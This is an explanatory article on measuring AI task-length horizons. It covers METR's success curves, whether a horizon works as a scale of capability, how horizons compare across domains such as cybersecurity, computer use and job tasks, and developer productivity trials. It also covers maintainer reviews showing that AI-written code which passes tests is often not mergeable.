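A simple model shows how modest improvements can keep doubling the horizon. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each of which fails with probability e, and a single failure ruins the task. This is the constant-failure-rate model again, counted in steps instead of minutes. The chance of completing the task is (1 − e)^n. Setting that equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives

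n = ln(q) / ln(1 − e)

When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so

n ≈ −ln(q) / e

For a required success rate of 50%, −ln(q) is about 0.69, so n is about 0.69/e. A different success rate changes the 0.69, but halving e doubles n in every case.

| Errors per step | Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 17 |
| 2% | 98% | 34 |
| 1% | 99% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 |
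| 0.25% | 99.75% | 277 |

The first doubling requires a gain of two percentage points in accuracy, and the last requires a quarter of a point. Over this range, a benchmark of single steps would show progress almost stopping, while the length of task the model can complete grows sixteenfold. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula to argue that short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

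A quarter of a percentage point may still be hard to gain. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that under a well-known scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Companies have not increased their training compute 90-fold every few months. If the step model is right, better training methods must account for much of the fall in errors.

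Real errors are less regular than the formula assumes. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and asking them to look up one word's number each turn and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

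The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because the models were influenced by their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of previous turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. When models had to do many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet in second place. The task consists of adding up small numbers, so it would be odd to call GPT-5 five times as capable because its horizon was nearly five times as long.

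The formula is a simplification, but under it, "twice the horizon" means half as many errors per step. How much that matters depends on the consequences of the errors.

### Two measures of the same progress

Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same coding agent. One checks the agent's work at regular intervals and wants it to be right as often as possible within each interval. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can complete with a tolerable risk of failure. The first engineer's measure, success rate, cannot exceed 100%, while the second's, task length, has no upper limit.

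On METR's success curve with a slope, b, of 0.8, a model whose horizon grows from one hour to two goes from 50% to 64% success on one-hour tasks. When its horizon grows from 32 hours to 64, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 94% to 97%. An engineer who measures progress by success on one-hour tasks would say that it has nearly stopped. An engineer who measures it in hours of horizon would say that the latest doubling added 32 hours, compared with one hour for the earlier doubling.

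The choice of measure can even decide whether one model is pulling away from another or losing its lead. Fogelson and colleagues compare leading models, whose developers spend exponentially more on training, with models trained on a fixed budget. They prove that on any bounded measure the gap eventually shrinks to nothing, because both kinds of model approach the same ceiling. On an unbounded measure the gap can last forever. Suppose two models both start with a one-hour horizon, and the expensive one's horizon doubles twice as often. With the same slope of 0.8, the lead develops like this:

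| Horizon of the expensive model | Horizon of the cheap model | Lead in hours | Lead on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 | 12 points |
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 12 | 15 points |
| 64 hours | 8 hours | 56 | 12 points |
| 256 hours | 16 hours | 240 | 9 points |
| 1,024 hours | 32 hours | 992 | 5 points |

Chess has the same pair of measures, a player's strength and their chance of winning. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against every opponent, so strength is a ratio scale. Strength has no upper limit, but the chance of winning can't exceed 100%. A chess program on a modern phone can already beat world champions, so a stronger program makes no difference to someone who only wants to beat humans.

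Lewis observes that this scale works because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. One can treat benchmark questions as opponents, so that a model scoring 50% has twice the winning odds of one scoring 33%. METR's curve comes close to such a rule, since doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2^b, which is two when b is 1. But doubling the odds of completing METR's tasks is not the same as doubling capability. A model that beat another in 99.9% of coding contests would have odds of about 1,000 to one without being a thousand times better at programming.

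### Equal multiples, unequal gains

So far a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling as an equal step, has looked like the best choice. But Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis shows that doublings don't add equal difficulty everywhere in METR's own suite, because their curve of difficulty against human time is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes.

An AI whose horizon grows from four minutes to 15 has gained almost two doublings on METR's chart. But in Nguyen and Fithian's fit, its chance of success rises much less than it does for similar jumps elsewhere on the chart. This holds for tasks of every length they plotted, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor therefore doesn't always improve success rates by the same amount, even on the tasks in the suite.

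Nguyen and Fithian treat this as a question of construct validity, meaning whether the number measures the quality people take it to measure. They propose two conditions that researchers can check with the data. Human time should predict which tasks an AI will complete, and equal multiples of human time should correspond to equal steps in difficulty. METR's suite as a whole meets the first condition well, but human time is a weaker predictor within the flat stretch, and the second condition fails because of that stretch.

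They also list three broader questions, which they assume have favourable answers: whether the tasks represent real work, whether one number per task and one per AI describe the results well enough, and whether human time means the same thing for every task. A horizon could pass both statistical checks and still be a poor guide to capability if the tasks were unlike real work.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting their ability scores instead of horizons where the horizon's validity is in doubt. These scores match METR's published horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do, so METR's logarithmic scale may be a better measure of general success on the suite than of the length of task an AI can complete. One extra unit of ability multiplies an AI's odds of success by the same factor on every task, which gives equal steps on the ability scale the same meaning. But the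 scale has no true zero, and it measures only success on these tasks.

The flat stretch covers less than four of the suite's 17 doublings, and today's leading models are far beyond it. But the relation may not be straight for tasks longer than 30 hours.

### The case for counting in hours

Hours still have advantages over ECI points. They have a true zero, and people who know nothing about statistics can picture a four-hour task. The ratio between two horizons also stays the same if an error multiplies all the human times by the same factor, and Lewis agrees that a change of baseliners should mostly scale the times in this way.

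Employers also pay for labour by the hour. At $50 an hour, a two-hour task costs $100 and a four-hour task costs $200, so a model with twice the horizon has an even chance of completing a single task that costs twice as much. Sinha and colleagues use the same reasoning to suggest that the length of the tasks an agent can complete may reflect its economic value better than its accuracy on single steps does. Lewis accepts that it is not crazy to call a model twice as productive because it can do tasks twice as long.

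However, the value of all the work a model can do depends on how much work of each length there is and on the cost of checking results and repairing failures, as well as on the price of the longest task. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Measured productivity has also risen much less than the horizon.

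The ranking of models is the result least affected by the choice of scale. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR's logistic curve and a curve that assumes exponential decay to AI results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and horizons of a similar order of magnitude. The paper still recommends reading horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the tasks and the human baseline.

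Even the ranking of models by horizon can change with the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has a longer 50% horizon than Gemini 3 Pro but a shorter extrapolated 99% horizon. Small differences in horizon also don't mean much. METR sees little point in caring whether a new model is just below the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it.

A proper scale for capability may still be possible despite these problems. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, and physicists had to work for a long time on both theory and instruments before they had a temperature scale that did not depend on the liquid. Lewis hopes something similar could happen for AI but doesn't expect it soon. Until then, Lewis recommends asking about specific effects that have their own units, such as the number of cyberattacks or the money customers pay.

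### Which comparisons hold

For a model A with a two-hour horizon and a model B with a four-hour horizon, measured on the same suite, the common claims fare as follows:

| Claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| B has an even chance on tasks twice as long as A does | Yes, for tasks like those in the suite and within the measurement error |
| B is better than A at such tasks | Usually, but the order can change if the required success rate is very high |
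| B makes half as many errors as A | Only per step, if errors are independent and equally likely at every step; on whole one-hour tasks, failures fall from 36% to 25% when b is 0.8 |
| B is twice as capable as A | No, because capability has no agreed ratio scale |
| Going from A to B is as large a gain as going from one hour to two | Roughly, in the odds of completing the suite's tasks, but the same rule fails between two and 30 minutes |
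| Going from A to B is as large a gain as all progress before A | Only in hours; in doublings it is a small fraction |

We can sometimes tell which of two advances is larger just from the order of the models. If Opus 4.5 is more capable than GPT-4 but less capable than Opus 4.6, then the advance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is larger than the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because the first includes the second. This is true on every scale that keeps the models in order. Comparing two separate advances, such as GPT-4 to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, always requires choosing a scale.

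A claim that AI progress is accelerating needs to specify the units in which progress is measured. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by more hours each month, but its growth rate in doublings is constant. If the doubling time itself gets shorter, as it seems to have done around 2024, progress is accelerating in doublings too. Even then, another scale that ranks models in the same order could show the same progress as a straight line.

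## Does the trend hold for other kinds of tasks?

METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores them. To extend the trend to other work, such as driving or office work, we need to know whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, what horizon the best models have there, and how often that horizon doubles. Models may have a much shorter horizon in another field than in software and still improve just as fast. In some fields, the time a task takes people may hardly affect whether an AI completes it, and then a horizon means little.

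The steepness of the success curve, b, measures how strongly a model's success depends on how long a task takes humans. Each doubling of that time divides the model's odds of success by 2^b, which is typically about 1.8 on METR's tasks. If 2^b were 1, human time would make no difference.

The steepness also affects the doubling time. A model's odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^b, where h is its horizon and b is the steepness. If a new model has R times the odds of an older one at every length, its horizon is R^(1/b) times as long. Doubling the odds makes the horizon 2.4 times as long when b is 0.8, but 32 times as long when b is 0.2. A short doubling time can therefore come from fast progress or from a flat curve.

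### Nine benchmarks

The first broad test was METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025. METR took nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some data on how long the tasks take people, then fitted the same kind of success curve as before, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

Many benchmarks have only an overall published score for each model, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon h and the steepness b. For these, METR assumed the average b from its own tasks and found the h that would produce the observed score. Where it had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it estimated both numbers. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models had a b below about 0.36, because human time then predicted success too weakly.

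| Kind of task | 50% horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | measured by a different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

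METR's own tasks were in the middle of the first group, with horizons of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. So the trend was not limited to one organisation's tasks. METR also found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

Computer use was about two years behind. Its horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. The developers of OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. If clicking is the main obstacle, better vision could close much of the gap quickly, without any improvement on long chains of actions. But METR doubts that this explains the poor results on WebArena, the other benchmark, where models can read a web page's structure instead of a picture of it.

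Driving is different because the gap with software keeps growing. A software horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while a driving horizon that doubles every 20 months grows by about half. Other physical work may also be far behind. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The human times behind these estimates are rougher than those in METR's own suite. For a mathematics contest, METR estimated how long competitors should spend on each question, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For another set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself. The times for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. METR's baseliners were unfamiliar with the code they worked on, so an hour on SWE-bench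 Verified could correspond to several hours on METR's scale.

A constant error of this kind changes the horizon but not the doubling time, while assuming the wrong steepness for the curve changes both. The programming contest benchmark LiveCodeBench has a much steeper curve than METR's tasks. When METR applied its standard steepness to LiveCodeBench as a check, the horizon seemed to grow faster than it really did.

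The choice of benchmarks could also make progress look more uniform than it is, because people may tend to build benchmarks for fields where they expect models to improve soon. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, later applied the method to cybersecurity. Models had to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained computer systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The paper focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

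In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI got a similar 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for software over the same period.

Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take eight hours or more, on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The longest task takes 12 hours, so this suite was running out of difficult tasks too. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

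AISI could still calculate horizons for these models only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to fit a horizon. Using the same limit for every model makes the results easier to compare, but it probably slows the measured trend, because AISI finds that recent models gain the most from higher limits.

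Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a separate study of offensive cybersecurity with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that task horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's own task suite, which is two doublings longer, although the tasks and budgets differ.

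These studies found fairly similar recent doubling times, but they don't extend the trend far beyond METR's original tasks. Finding a weakness in a computer system is close to programming, METR's suite already contains cybersecurity tasks, and a program can check whether an attack worked. AISI also tests models on longer simulated attacks against small company networks that nobody is defending. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in six out of ten attempts.

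### Where length does not predict success

A video's length has little to do with how hard it is to answer questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculates that if accuracy kept declining at the same rate, it would fall to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but this should not be read as a 17-hour time horizon.

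A long video might contain only one relevant minute, so METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. With each doubling of the relevant footage, the success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points, but the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more steps to answer than questions about short ones. A person can also skip through a video, so its length doesn't show how long a person needs to answer. Measured human times might predict success better, but METR couldn't find any.

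In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, price did not work as a substitute for human time. Clients usually pay more for jobs that take longer, but a job's price did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 would complete it. A horizon measured in dollars would therefore mean little, and METR recommends reporting a model's earnings or success rate instead. METR found the result surprising because the jobs resemble its own tasks, and it still had no explanation months later.

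Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested a much wider range of paid work. They took job tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the worker's time. They then had 41 models respond to about 12,000 examples. People experienced in the work reported how long each task takes and judged whether a manager would accept the model's response without edits. Most of the tasks take a person between one and ten hours.

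Across all models, 60% of responses passed. A task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower, and in half of the 22 job families the effect of length was not statistically significant. Mertens and colleagues used a different unit for the slope, but it converts to a b of about 0.12. The table compares this with the other results:

| Tasks | b | Odds of failure when human time doubles |
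|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, typical single model | 0.87 | multiplied by 1.8 |
| METR's suite, refitted by Mertens and colleagues | 0.47 | multiplied by 1.4 |
| METR's cut-off for a meaningful horizon | 0.36 | multiplied by 1.3 |
| Video questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro (rough estimate) | 0.2 | multiplied by 1.15 |
| Job tasks, all models together | 0.12 | multiplied by 1.08 |

These job tasks therefore have no meaningful time horizon by METR's rule. Mertens and colleagues still calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than the 3.6 months METR reports with TH2.

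The success rates on job tasks suggest much slower progress. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models went from 60% to 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, so their odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.6 in 15 months. On a software task of fixed length, with a b of 0.8 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the odds would rise tenfold in the same period. If b were also 0.8 for the job tasks, the 1.6-fold rise would imply a doubling time of about 19 months.

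Mertens and colleagues give the same warning. If the curve were almost flat, a tiny shift in it would produce an extremely short doubling time, even though the models could do hardly any more work than before. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, and estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

They also tried to explain why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data hardly changed its slope. Errors in the reported times would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Fitting each model separately didn't produce steep curves either. They think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks have more definite right answers, while theirs are open-ended and draw on a wider mix of knowledge.

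The subject of the work can't be the whole reason, because the curve for computing and mathematical jobs was nearly as flat as the average. The form of the test may matter more. Each model wrote a single answer of up to 700 words from a prompt that contained all the necessary information, without opening files or running anything. A 20-hour job and a two-hour job both ended in about a page of text, so the longer job may not have given the model many more chances to go wrong. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should, if anything, have hurt long tasks more and made the curve steeper, and they note that most answers were well below the limit.

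Even within METR's suite, human time predicts AI difficulty poorly for tasks that take people two to 30 minutes. Fithian therefore recommends publishing a plot of AI difficulty against human time alongside every horizon estimate, especially for a new benchmark or an old one with longer tasks added.

### Messy tasks

Benchmark tasks are usually tidier than real work. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy, such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation, or the need to coordinate with others in real time. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point per feature. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

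The models succeeded less often on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict, by roughly eight percentage points for each additional feature that made a task messy. They would therefore have a shorter horizon on messier work. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half, the models had improved at similar rates on both. Within this range of messiness, models seemed to reach a given success rate later on messier tasks, but not to improve more slowly.

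But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that, in the same data, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That was a good reason for caution in March 2025, but it is weaker now. By early 2026 the best models had nearly saturated TH1.1, which kept most of the original tasks, so they must have completed many of the messier ones.

None of this shows what happens at a score of 12. If each additional feature lowered the success rate by eight percentage points all the way up to 12, a model that completes 90% of average tasks would complete about 20% of tasks that messy, but the trend was fitted to scores below 8 and may not continue in a straight line. METR's original tasks are also all self-contained, so they leave out some kinds of mess altogether. None requires asking a client what they meant or working with colleagues, while most human projects that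 last for months involve other people.

### METR's judgment tests

Some work, such as choosing a research direction, is hard to score because nobody can specify a good result in advance. Its value may take years to become clear, and a program can't grade it in the meantime. Companies also find this kind of work the hardest to train models on. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore included some tasks of this kind that are relevant to automating AI research.

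In one of them, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the designs. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier the models had been "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both can be true if a design can pass the bar without being one METR would choose to run. If so, the models have improved noticeably but have not yet saved METR any work on this task.

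In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on tasks with checkable results, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete work that takes a person about a week. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less time than that. If so, the models' difficulty with it has little to do with length, and a longer horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to when they will score arguments as well as people do.

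Matt Putz, who contributed to METR's update, told MIT Technology Review that hard-to-verify tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. There are only a few of these tasks, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The ratings also only rank performance, so a move from clearly below a bar to slightly above it is progress but can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

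Mertens and colleagues found that people accepted 60% of the models' answers to open-ended job tasks, so models can sometimes do open-ended work. But the prompts supplied all the relevant facts, and answers only had to meet the minimum standard a manager would accept, whereas METR wanted designs good enough for its own researchers to use.

### Tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models handle tasks that their employees assign. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these data to argue that the METR trend greatly overstates what models can do in real work. Faisal reports that Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam derives horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours from the same models' benchmark scores, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

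The longer figures come from converting ECI scores into horizons, not from METR measurements, and the conversion adds error. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete as assigned. If 10% of the employees' requests were impossible, a model would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and with a b of 0.8 this would make its 80% horizon 2.4 times shorter. If 15% were impossible, it would be 5.7 times shorter. Both are far smaller than a factor of 33, so a large gap between benchmarks and assigned work probably remains.

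It is less clear whether agents are also improving more slowly on assigned work. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. But in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. If b is 0.8, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's latest rate. The two results are compatible if the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which would flatten the success curve and slow the growth of the 80% horizon. Employees may also have changed which tasks they assign as they learned what the agents could do, which could have raised or lowered either figure.

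## How does a longer horizon translate into useful work?

People hand work to an AI mainly to save time. How much they save depends on how long it takes to explain the task, check the result and repair a failure, and a horizon measures none of these. METR therefore warns that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate every task shorter than X hours.

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day's work, because a working day is rarely a single eight-hour task. Suppose a programmer's day consists of 16 half-hour tasks. A model with an eight-hour horizon and a b of 0.8 completes about 90% of half-hour tasks, so it would fail one or two of the 16 on average, and someone would have to find out which. If the failures were independent, the model would have about a 19% chance of completing all 16.

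METR's tasks are self-contained, but most real work draws on an employee's earlier conversations and familiarity with the project, which the model lacks. Goals are also often unclear. An employee told to improve the weekly sales report can ask the sales team what is wrong with it. Someone who wants an AI to do this job may have to talk to the sales team first and write down what they learn, which is much of the work.

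### When delegating saves time

A simple formula shows how these costs add up:

time saved = T − c − (1 − p) × R

Here T is the time the person would need to do the task, c is the time they spend on instructions and checking, p is the model's chance of success, and R is the time it takes to repair a failure. The formula counts only human time, so it excludes the agent's working time if the person can do something else meanwhile.

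Suppose a model with an eight-hour horizon is given a task that takes a person eight hours, so p is 50%. Writing the instructions takes half an hour, and if the model fails, the person does the whole task by hand. In one case, the person can check the work by quickly comparing it with known correct results. In the other, they have to read all of it closely.

| | Cheap checking | Expensive checking |
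|---|---|---|
| Doing the task by hand | 8 h | 8 h |
| Instructions | 30 min | 30 min |
| Checking | 15 min | 4 h |
| Average repair (50% of 8 h) | 4 h | 4 h |
| Time saved | 3 h 15 min | −30 min |

The same model on a task of the same length saves over three hours in the first case and loses half an hour in the second.

When a failure means starting again, R equals T and the formula shortens to pT − c. Delegating then saves time if the success rate is higher than the share of the task's time that goes into instructions and checking. When checking is quick, that share is 9%, so even a model that usually fails is worth trying. When checking is slow, the share is 56%.

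Prior context changes the result because it shortens T without making the task easier for the model. On a handful of issues from METR's own code, outsiders took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a baseliner eight hours might therefore take a maintainer one hour. The model still has a 50% chance of success, but delegating saves the maintainer half an hour on average and takes 45 minutes, so the maintainer loses time even when checking is quick.

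The formula also assumes that checking finds every failure. If it doesn't, the required success rate can be much higher. If delegating a task without checking it saves an hour, but each unnoticed failure later adds 50 hours of work, the model has to succeed more than 98% of the time. METR also gives 98% or more as the success rate needed to make automation worthwhile for tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify.

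If the horizon doubles to 16 hours, the chance of success on the eight-hour task rises from 50% to about 64%. The time saved when checking is quick grows by a third, to about 4 hours 20 minutes, and the half-hour loss when checking is slow becomes a gain of 35 minutes. Both improvements disappear if the average repair takes 11 hours instead of eight, which is possible because stronger models' failures may be harder to fix. A person can limit the lost time by discarding the work and starting again, but may spend hours trying to fix it before realising this.

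To convert a horizon into a real gain in speed, METR would need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand when they work with an AI. It suggests screen recordings as one source of this data.

### METR's trials with developers

METR had already collected such recordings in a randomized trial in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to take part. All contributed regularly to large open-source projects, and they had worked on those projects for five years on average. They listed real issues they wanted to fix, and the researchers simulated a coin flip for each one to decide whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

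Over 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers could ignore the AI on any task where it seemed unhelpful, so the result suggests that they could not tell when it was slowing them down.

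Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Three concern context: the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex (over a million lines of code on average), and the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about them. The other two were the AI's low reliability and the developers' excessive optimism about AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the recordings, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

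The result is less surprising given the models' short horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. If outsiders needed five to 18 times as long as these developers, the range found on METR's own code, a typical task would count as 10 to 36 hours of human time. METR's curve with a b of 0.8 gives the model a 5 to 14% chance of completing such a task alone. This is only a rough guide. In preliminary tests on issues from several of these projects, agents using the same model could often write the core of a solution, but left out documentation and tests or broke formatting rules. Becker and colleagues also warn that AI may well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. In the formula, T is large in those cases.

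METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

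Both of the later intervals include zero. METR still believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that the trial probably underestimates the gain. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some of the most enthusiastic users declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

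Withholding even a few tasks can distort the estimated saving. If AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit but halves the time on the tenth of their work they withhold, the true saving is close to 9%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found savings between 5% and 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. Weighting the results towards the tasks and developers likely to gain most raised the estimate to 20%, but this was a test of how large the selection effect could be, not a best guess.

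Timing each task also became less meaningful. Some developers worked on one task while an agent worked on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. A developer who finishes two tasks in the time of one has doubled their output, even if neither task took less time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", but calls this kind of trial unreliable. The two trials together make it likely that the slowdown of early 2025 has ended for many developers, but they give little idea of how large the gain now is.

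### Code that passes the tests

Code that passes automated tests may still not be good enough to use. To measure how often this happens, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know which solutions came from an AI, and judged whether they would accept each one into their project.

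The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. Human reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had them judge 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. On average, the maintainers' scores were 35 percentage points below the automatic ones before this correction and 24 points below after it.

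The rejected code had faults ranging from poor style to breaking other parts of the program or not fixing the problem. Even when METR counted every solution that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable, the models scored only about half as high as on the tests, which suggests that the faults were not mostly trivial. The original human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average, so these were small tasks with relatively few places to go wrong.

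Rejection on this scale would greatly shorten a model's horizon. Suppose maintainers reject a third of the solutions that pass the tests, regardless of task length. A model must then pass the tests 75% of the time for maintainers to accept half of its work. With a b of 0.8, it does so only on tasks at most a quarter as long as its test-based horizon. If maintainers reject half of the passing solutions, acceptance stays below 50% on even the shortest tasks, so the model has no 50% horizon.

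However, the models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not treat the gap as a basic limit on what models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers' scores rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but this difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had set records. The study is therefore good evidence that automatic scores overstate how much useful work models can do, but it only weakly supports the claim that they also overstate its growth.

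Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. This seemed rare in METR's study. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests rejected valid code.

The person who delegates a task does not always check the result. In many companies, a colleague reviews new code before it is added to the product, so a programmer can save time by creating work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data are observational,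 so other changes at the companies may have contributed, but they show why gains for individual programmers may not add up to the same gain for the company.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers longer research tasks as well as those of two to four hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares that agents completed without human help:

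| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success rose more for the longer tasks, so the success curve became flatter. If we treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their midpoints on a logarithmic scale), METR's formula gives a b of 1.0 in March and 0.66 in October. The 50% horizon grows from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, compared with every 3.7 months in the first row, where b is fixed at 0.8. The 80% horizon grows only from 13 minutes to 16.

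The last figure matches Naam's estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI, as it should if both reflect the same data. But a curve through two points is a weak basis for estimating an 80% horizon that is far below both bands.

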